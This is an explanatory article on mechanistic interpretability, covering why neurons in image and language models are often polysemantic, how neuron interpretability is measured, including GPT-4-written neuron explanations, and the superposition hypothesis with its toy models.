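# Can ordinary neural networks be understood neuron by neuron, and why do neurons stay polysemantic?

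## Background: neurons, features and the problem of mixed neurons

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between layers, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle layers should represent. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by reverse engineering a trained network into parts that a person can understand. The neuron is the obvious candidate for such a part. Some neurons respond to one thing that is easy to describe, such as a curve at a certain angle. Many others respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Researchers have not settled why polysemantic neurons arise or how much of an ordinary network a person could explain despite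 them.

### Neurons and activations

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one token at a time. The MLP layer multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to produce a longer vector, passes each coordinate of that longer vector through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the original size. For hidden unit number i, the computation up to the nonlinearity is

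aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ holds the unit's incoming weights, bᵢ is a constant and σ is the nonlinearity. A neuron is one such hidden unit, and the number aᵢ is its activation on that token. The simplest common nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron stays silent unless its weighted sum comes out above zero. When the neuron does fire, it adds a fixed output vector, scaled by aᵢ, to what the layer passes on. Convolutional networks, the type behind the image examples below, have neurons in the same sense, except that the network applies each one at every position in the image.

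A network's weights determine everything it does, but understanding the weights requires interpreting the activations. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables hold. Nobody can study a layer's activations as one undivided state, because the volume of possible states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers therefore have to split the activations into pieces that a person can understand one at a time.

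### Features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or the fact that a passage is in Arabic. Nobody knows how many features a model has, although anyone can count its neurons from its specification. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions without committing to any.

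Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each neuron. If several features are present with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the layer's activations are then roughly the sum s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature. A direction may lie along one axis, so that a single neuron represents the feature, or it may run diagonally across many axes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a direction for Arabic script in a small language model with 512 neurons. Its coefficients had a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 of them. The neuron whose activity tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part, so someone examining only individual neurons would have missed the feature.

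### Why the axes might mean something

A neuron need not line up with a feature. Suppose two linear layers follow one another with nothing in between, so that h = Wx and y = Vh. If M is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, we can replace W with MW and V with VM⁻¹. The intermediate vector becomes Mh, whose coordinates may look nothing like those of h, but y is unchanged because M⁻¹ undoes M. The individual coordinates of h therefore have no special meaning.

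A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns h = (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating h by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so it matters which axes the nonlinearity acts on. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. In a transformer, the activations inside an MLP layer have a privileged basis, but the token embeddings and the residual stream (the running vector that each block reads from and adds to) do not, at least in theory.

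In practice, some axes of the residual stream can stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model in which a few coordinates took extreme values. They used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which should be about 3 if no axis is special. The model's values were far higher, but fell almost exactly to 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes. Rotating the trained model's weights to match barely changed its performance, so the computation did not depend on the original axes, even though something in training had made them stand out.

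They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each coordinate separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains how this differs from plain gradient descent. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Axes can therefore stand out statistically for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

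The nonlinearity in MLP layers encourages features to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and they use the word "neuron" only for layers that have one.

### A clean neuron and two mixed ones

The best-documented clean neurons are the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of them in an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

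Seven lines of evidence support the claim that these neurons detect curves. Images that an algorithm builds from scratch to excite one of the neurons contain curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that excite it most. The neuron also fires for artificial drawings of curves near its preferred angle, but responds little to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing as the detector for the neighbouring angle started. The other three lines of evidence come from the weights. The incoming weights implement a recognisable procedure, in which simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite the neuron at each point along the arc and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output as one would expect. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an artificial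 replacement by hand, following their account of the procedure, and it behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes that reconstruction in full.

This is about as strong as evidence for a single neuron gets. Even so, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that the neuron also responds to some rare second kind of input, and many of the smaller weights had no known role. Other neurons may also help represent the same feature, even when one neuron appears to respond to it alone. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into learned features, to the same early layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable also help represent interpretable features.

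Neuron 4e:55 in the same network, InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against a single visual property shared by all three. But a neuron can look mixed because nobody has yet thought of the right description. Olah's team were at first baffled by another group of neurons in InceptionV1, which turned out to detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Elhage and colleagues grant in *Softmax Linear Units* that they cannot wholly rule out a deep commonality behind the cat and car neuron, but they judge it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features.

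That judgement is even easier in the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, where one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Larger models also have such neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

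The term "polysemantic" describes what these neurons respond to but doesn't explain why. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but features could also fail to line up with neurons for other reasons, including chance.

### From distributed representations to polysemantic neurons

The idea that one unit might serve many purposes is much older than the networks above. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and every unit helps represent many things. They recommended the distributed scheme because it is efficient and generalises without any extra mechanism. For example, if a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes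 also affect similar patterns, so its estimate of whether gorillas like them changes too.

A code can be distributed without mixing features in its neurons. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours each. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as a red triangle. A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons needs only eight, and every neuron has a clear meaning even though no item has its own neuron. A binary code needs only four, because it gives each item its own combination of on and off neurons. Only the binary code saves neurons by representing more features than it has neurons.

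Black and colleagues recount that the dominant view in neuroscience for about a century was the neuron doctrine, which held that one understands a nervous system through the responses of individual cells. Its successes included the discovery of cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. One famous human neuron responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. But many cells respond to combinations of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that theorists of the brain see mixed selectivity as a source of flexible, expressive representations, while interpretability researchers treat its artificial counterpart as an obstacle to remove.

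Researchers began to examine artificial neurons in a similar way in the 2010s. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a variant of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Researchers usually pictured what a neuron detects by adjusting an image, pixel by pixel, until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. This tended to blend everything the neuron responded to into one confused image. The new method first sorted the real images for a neuron into clusters, then averaged fifteen images from the middle of each cluster and started the adjustment from that average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, it produced separate pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. They called such neurons multifaceted.

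These facets all belong to one concept, but hidden neurons in the late layers were harder to classify. One appeared to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the fifteen images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The team suggested that the neuron might respond to "something underwater", that it might truly combine separate concepts, or that the mixture might be an artefact of imperfect clustering. Two further visualisation methods did not settle which explanation was right.

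Black and colleagues credit this work and *Feature Visualization* (2017) as perhaps the first to explicitly identify neurons in image classifiers that respond to unrelated features. *Zoom In* then defined the terms that later research uses. A pure neuron responds to one underlying property, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. "Multifaceted" is a broader term that also covers a neuron that responds to dog heads seen from any side.

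### Why mixing matters

The problem is clearest in the weights. If one neuron detects wheels and a neuron in the next layer detects cars, a positive weight between them means that wheels are evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five unrelated meanings, Olah and colleagues note that the weight stands for 25 connections between features, too entangled to consider individually. Some of these connections may matter to the computation and others may be side effects that the rest of the network cancels, but we can't tell which from the weight alone. Experiments have the same problem, because ablating a neuron (for example, by setting its activation to zero) removes all five meanings at once.

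A network can work with mixed neurons. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that fires only when both do can detect car wheels, the one meaning they share. A person who reads one neuron at a time will not find this information, because it lies in the combination.

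### Four routes to clarity

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem, which differ in what they alter.

| Route | What changes | Is the architecture left alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the trained neurons as they are | Nothing | Yes |
| Train the same architecture differently | Data, initialisation, loss or width | Yes |
| Change the architecture | Layers, activation function or permitted connections | No |
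| Decompose the activations afterwards | Nothing in the model; learned features replace neurons as the unit of explanation | Yes |

Researchers can combine the two approaches, for example by training a model to have fewer mixed neurons and then decomposing what remains. Decomposition doesn't change the model, but it also doesn't explain individual neurons, so we learn little from its success about whether neurons themselves can be clear.

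Papers sometimes disagree about whether a method changes a network's training or its architecture. Replacing the activation function, as Elhage and colleagues do in *Softmax Linear Units*, is an architectural change on any definition, but methods that encourage sparsity are classified differently. One such method keeps most neurons silent by adding a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the total size of the activations (an L1 penalty). *Toy Models of Superposition* lists this as something one can do "without any architectural changes". A year later, Bricken and colleagues classify their own attempts to induce sparse activations during training as architectural approaches. They conclude that such approaches cannot make language models fully monosemantic, with every neuron responding to one coherent feature. Their argument depends on the training loss, however, so it also applies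 to models of standard design.

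## What counts as an interpretable neuron, and how it is measured

Researchers who call a neuron interpretable may mean any of four things. One concept may explain the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, or it may explain the whole range of activations, including weak ones. The neuron may fire on every instance of the concept, so that when it doesn't fire, we can infer that the concept is absent. Or the neuron's effect on the network's output may fit the concept. A neuron can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so two studies can report very different shares of interpretable neurons without contradicting each other.

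### One neuron, two descriptions

If a neuron in an image classifier fires only on cats and dogs, whether it counts as interpretable depends on how we describe it.

| Standard | Described as "mammal" | Described as "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| One concept explains the strongest activations | Passes: all the strongest examples are mammals | Fails: many of them are dogs |
| One concept explains the whole range | Passes: the weak examples are mammals too | Fails for the same reason |
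| The neuron fires on all instances | Fails: it is silent on horses and whales | Passes |
| The effect on the output matches | Passes only if it supports mammals in general | Fails if ablating it also harms the recognition of dogs |

A neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammal" counts as one concept, but polysemantic if each species is a separate concept. The description "cat or dog" would pass on every row, but allowing "or" would also make the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts monosemantic. Any standard therefore needs a rule for what counts as one concept.

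Existing definitions don't supply that rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Its example of a clear neuron is one that activates strongly on the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere, and that shifts the output toward or away from blue when someone manipulates it. That neuron would meet all four standards. The survey calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both produce large activations and intervening on those activations affects the behaviour tied to both. A neuron that fires strongly for one concept and weakly for ten others fits neither description. The survey also lists "a dog" as an example of a concept, so the cat-and-dog neuron is polysemantic if the definition is read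 literally, though few people would call cats and dogs unrelated.

A count of monosemantic neurons means little unless researchers say how finely they divide concepts, because networks can represent the same concept at different levels of detail. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small language model sometimes seems to split into several in a larger one. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Few people would call the first neuron mixed, even though it combines things that the larger model separates.

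### Reading the strongest examples

The quickest way to judge a neuron in a language model is to read the text on which it fires most. Elhage and colleagues rated 660 neurons this way in *Softmax Linear Units*, to compare ordinary transformers with ones that used a different activation function. The raters, all co-authors of the paper, typically saw 20 snippets for each neuron, with its firings highlighted. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They did not know which model a neuron came from. About 35% of neurons in the ordinary models passed.

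The results depended heavily on how the raters treated weak activations. One rater passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%, and the stricter rater turned out to have been less willing to ignore small activations. The raters also saw only snippets in which the neuron fired somewhere, so they missed any other text where the supposed concept appeared and the neuron did not fire. A neuron that fires on only some kinds of music could therefore pass as a music neuron.

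Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped that a neuron that passed this test would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least once researchers optimise a model for clean strong activations. A design can then raise the share of neurons that pass while the weak activations stay as mixed as before.

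Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, illustrate how a neuron's meaning can change across its range of values. They studied coordinates of the hidden state (the residual stream leaving a block), which they also call neurons, although they are not MLP units. In a Llama model reading news articles, coordinate 1525 took middling values on science and technology stories. Examples near the upper edge of that band leaned toward business, and those near the lower edge toward world news and sport. For each topic, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a coordinate's values and assigned the topic the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. Intervening only within a topic's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than masking the whole coordinate.

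Their evidence that coordinates are mixed is weaker, because it depends on how finely they divide concepts. They count a coordinate as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% for more than one class. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top coordinates for positive film reviews were also top coordinates for negative ones, but coordinates that responded to film reviews of any kind would produce the same overlap.

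### The interpretability illusion

Even the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead, because they depend on which texts the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google. They recorded the 768 coordinates of the final hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In a collection from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who searched only one collection would have formed a clear but wrong account of what the coordinate responds to.

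To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 coordinates, but for only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were real, but they did not hold across collections, and each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Annotators also found patterns for 82% of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the coordinates.

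Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each contributes its own extreme sentences in any direction. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the extreme ones tend to resemble each other whether or not the direction is meaningful. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, and another found 0.56.

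In theory, a final hidden state has no privileged basis, so random directions should do as well as coordinates, as they did here. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions. But the dependence on the collection comes from how people choose examples, so it is a risk for MLP neurons too. Some directions passed a harder test. For 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer along the coordinate in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

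### GPT-4 as the reader

People cannot read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write and test explanations for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 first reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, it predicts the neuron's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

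A more demanding score measures the effect on the output. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how far GPT-2's next-token probabilities move. They compare this with the movement D(average) that results from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of compute to calculate, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

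The explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7% of the total. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of those were not very interesting.

A low score can mean that the neuron responds to several concepts, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that it responds to one concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 was part of the problem, since it wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when it proposed counterexamples and revised its answer. But Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain, by alternately describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description. In one layer these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons. The same model explained both,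 so the neurons themselves must account for much of their low scores, although the comparison favours the directions because the search optimised their scores.

### Auditing the best explanations

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8 and read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all instances of a concept and on nothing else. They counted any activation above zero as firing. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their explanations, and only half of the phrases they fired on were ones that fitted. For example, a neuron for "days of the week" fired on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday.

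They explain how the original scoring misses such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five passages with high activations and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never lowers the score. Finding it requires deliberately writing sentences that contain "2001".

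Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons have the effects that their explanations imply. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran swaps of this kind on sets of neurons, in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, so neurons with the right effects existed but the explanations had not identified them. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task, but this is a severe test, since a neuron may contribute to a concept without being able to change an answer alone.

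A neuron's effects are easier to check in a small model. In a transformer with one layer, an MLP neuron acts directly on the scores of possible next tokens, so its weights show which tokens it promotes. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model, built with their new activation function, that appeared to fire only on base64, an encoding that turns data into jumbled letters and digits. It raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, as one would expect. In a deeper model, later layers also process the neuron's output, so its weights alone don't show its full effect.

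Some explanations were too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of the explanations in the GPT-2 collection contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. Such wording doesn't specify how broad the concept is, which is also the problem with the cat-and-dog neuron.

### Later automated descriptions

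Newer systems have improved both the descriptions and the tests. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, marks the activating words within a passage instead of listing every token with its activation. It also cautions that automated scores mostly measure whether a description covers the cases where a unit fires, because random passages are a weak check on whether the description is too broad. Other groups have trained models specifically to write descriptions and to predict activations from them.

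Some systems now run their own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for vision models that generates or edits images to test a guess about a neuron and revises the guess based on the results. Researchers tested it on artificial neurons whose meaning they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier automated method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. An agent that makes its own images can look for cases where the concept is present but the neuron doesn't activate, which can't be found by looking only at the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

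For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to separate a neuron's meanings and revise the description of each one against the neuron's real activations. In three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than those written in a single pass. But it works from text on which a neuron fires strongly, so its descriptions don't cover weak activations. A better score is also not evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, because a list such as "academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text" may predict a polysemantic neuron's activations very well.

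Better tools have not overturned the view that most neurons in today's large models are not easily interpretable. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) still cite Bills and colleagues for it in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They measure whether a neuron in another, independently trained model fires on the same inputs, which requires no descriptions of neurons. This can identify neurons worth explaining, but it doesn't show what they mean.

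### Shared words or shared meanings

A neuron that seems polysemantic may simply detect a single word, such as "bank" in passages about both loans and rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how much apparent polysemanticity arises this way. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different meanings, from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have labelled the meaning of each word. They then paired sentences in a two-by-two design.

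| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) twice | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

For each pair, they recorded the MLP activations at the word in question and measured how much the two patterns overlapped. They tested nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the activations overlapped more for one word used with two different meanings than for two synonyms. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity (1 means the patterns point in the same direction) was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning.

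They summarise the difference as a ratio:

R = (O_word − O_meaning) / (O_both − O_neither)

Each O is the average overlap for pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both, or neither. A positive R means the word contributes more than the meaning. R was positive in every layer of every model, and in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

The ordering is well supported, and it also held for modern Wikipedia text in the three models Ait Hou and Hwa tried. But the design favours word form, because the activations come from the position of the word itself, where the network has just read it. They argue that the effect is more than a leftover from the input, because R is higher in the first layer than for the raw token embeddings in the models that predict the next word. In GPT-2 the margin is small (0.735 against 0.713), and R is below the embedding value in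 all later layers. This looks more like a network gradually separating the meanings of a word it has just read.

For each word, they also took the difference between an individual neuron's average activations on the two meanings and divided it by the spread of the neuron's activations. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result exceeded 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In each layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. Without using the meaning labels, they then looked for word-form detectors, neurons that fired consistently for one word and much less for others. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

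When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for shared word forms, an average of 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic changed category across layers, and only 6.5% did in one middle layer. Roughly nine in ten were therefore still classed as polysemantic, even though about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate flagged neurons share a word form. The 57% counts pairs of inputs rather than neurons, and includes only inputs that contain words with several meanings. A neuron can also fire on inputs that don't share a word form. For example, one that fires on both meanings of "bank" and also on Korean text is still polysemantic after the correction. Ait Hou and Hwa regard their result as a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, about 1.6% of a layer's neurons.

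Replacing neurons with learned features does not remove the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, another small language model, and found that 18% to 36% of the features active on the words they tested were sense-blind. Using four times as many features for GPT-2 gave almost the same proportions.

### Is a neuron for a word interpretable?

The raters in the *Softmax Linear Units* study would have counted a neuron that responds to a single word as interpretable, since their instructions gave the word "apple" as an example of a rule that could explain a neuron. A neuron that fires whenever the word "bank" appears, and on nothing else, also meets the stricter standards for activations, because a word's spelling is a property of the input. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that such neurons probably represent the word before the network has worked out which meaning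 applies, but they object to counting them as evidence of superposition.

The effect on the output is less clear. Ablating GPT-2's sense-selective neurons for one meaning of a word made the model worse at predicting text with that meaning and had little effect on text with the other. Ablating sense-blind neurons hardly affected either. This fits the idea that sense-blind neurons don't help to choose between meanings, but it doesn't show what they do contribute. A sense-blind "bank" neuron is little help in finding out whether a model is processing a passage about money, but it could be used directly to trace how the model reads its input. Elhage and colleagues found neurons that fall between the two types, again in models with the new activation function. Three separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and none fired on the English word.

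Calling a neuron a word detector also requires evidence that it stays silent on other words, because a unit can fire on both meanings of a word without being specific to that word. One of the GPT-2 autoencoder features fired on both meanings of 232 different words, among them "church", "kick" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a unit active that often does not identify any particular word.

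## More features than neurons: the superposition explanation

Superposition, the most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons, starts from a shortage of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues propose that a layer fits in the extra features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The argument has four premises:

1. A network can usefully represent far more features than a layer has neurons.
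2. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs.
3. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions.
4. Representing the extra features lowers the training loss by more than the overlap raises it.

If all four are true, we should expect features to share neurons. Sharing causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues think of a layer with shared neurons as a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

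### Are there more features than neurons?

Language models contain information about many things, most of which rarely appear in text. Elhage and colleagues note that this includes people with only modest public profiles, such as several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up well under one in a million tokens. If each such person is a feature, a layer with a few thousand neurons has too few to represent each person with a separate neuron. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make a similar point about vocabulary in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, noting that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in vectors of at most a few thousand dimensions.

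The premise that a network has more features than neurons is hard to verify while the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" to mean a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it comes close to assuming that a polysemantic neuron's features would separate if the network had more neurons. Sparse autoencoders don't show how many features a model has either, because the researcher chooses how many they can learn. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention a warning from the makers of one large collection of autoencoders that learning 30 million features would not establish that a model has 30 million.

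The number of features also depends on whether each feature is a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. These count as seven features if each day has its own direction, or as one if the circle is the basic unit. But a different way of counting would have to reduce the total enormously to bring it below the number of neurons in a layer, so it is plausible that there are more features than neurons, though nobody has verified it.

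### Are features rare enough?

Most positions in a photograph don't contain a dog's head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. This rarity may also explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Early layers detect common features like edges, while later layers detect much rarer ones like floppy ears, which can more easily share neurons.

Some features are common. In an extreme case, Ait Hou and Hwa found a GPT-2 autoencoder feature that was active on 47.5% of inputs. A more general problem is that interference depends on how often features occur together, and many rare features occur together. For example, fur, ears and eyes appear in the same photographs, as do doors and windows. The simplest toy models miss this because they treat features as independent.

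Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained toy models on bundles of features that always occurred together. When there was enough room, the models gave the features within a bundle orthogonal directions, so that they did not interfere. With less room, the models placed the directions side by side. With less still, they merged two features a and b into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

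These results suggest that superposition can persist when features are correlated, but that the correlations determine which features share a neuron. A neuron should tend to combine features that rarely appear together. The InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts would fit this pattern, although a single example is weak evidence.

### How much room is there?

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If we allow a small fixed overlap between directions, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. We can also calculate how small the overlaps can be. For ν vectors of length 1 with ν > m, the largest overlap (the absolute value of the dot product between two of them) is at least

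κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. For 10,000 features in 512 dimensions, κ is about 0.043. Even directions chosen at random have overlaps of typically about this size, so a layer does not need a clever arrangement to keep most pairs of features nearly separate.

But small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that a network can recover several features at once. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −½. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the feature perfectly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero. The layer's state is the same as when nothing is active, so no later computation can distinguish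 the two cases.

How many features fit in a layer therefore depends on k, the number active at once. Shi and colleagues review proofs that a single linear map can read every combination of k active features accurately only if the layer's width grows almost as fast as k². An algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of the layer's state needs the width to grow only in proportion to k. Both growth rates also include a logarithmic factor. A network's next layer applies one matrix and a simple nonlinearity, so it is much closer to the linear map than to the search algorithm.

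Adding features also raises k. If each of n features is active with probability p, about pn of them are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues combine this with a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and find that m, the number of dimensions, must be at least of the order of n·p·log(1/p). So at a fixed p, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially. Ignoring the unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001, which is more than enough to make most neurons polysemantic.

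### The toy model

The remaining premise, that the gain exceeds the cost, is about what training does, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on networks small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial inputs x with n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m hidden units, h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct them:

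x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a vector of biases. The loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A network can ignore a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or make it share a dimension with other features. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the outcome changed as follows.

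| Inputs on which each feature is zero | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | The two most important features get a dimension each, and the network ignores the other three |
| 80% | The four most important features form two pairs, each pair on one dimension with opposite directions; the network ignores the fifth |
| 90% | All five features share the plane, arranged as a pentagon |

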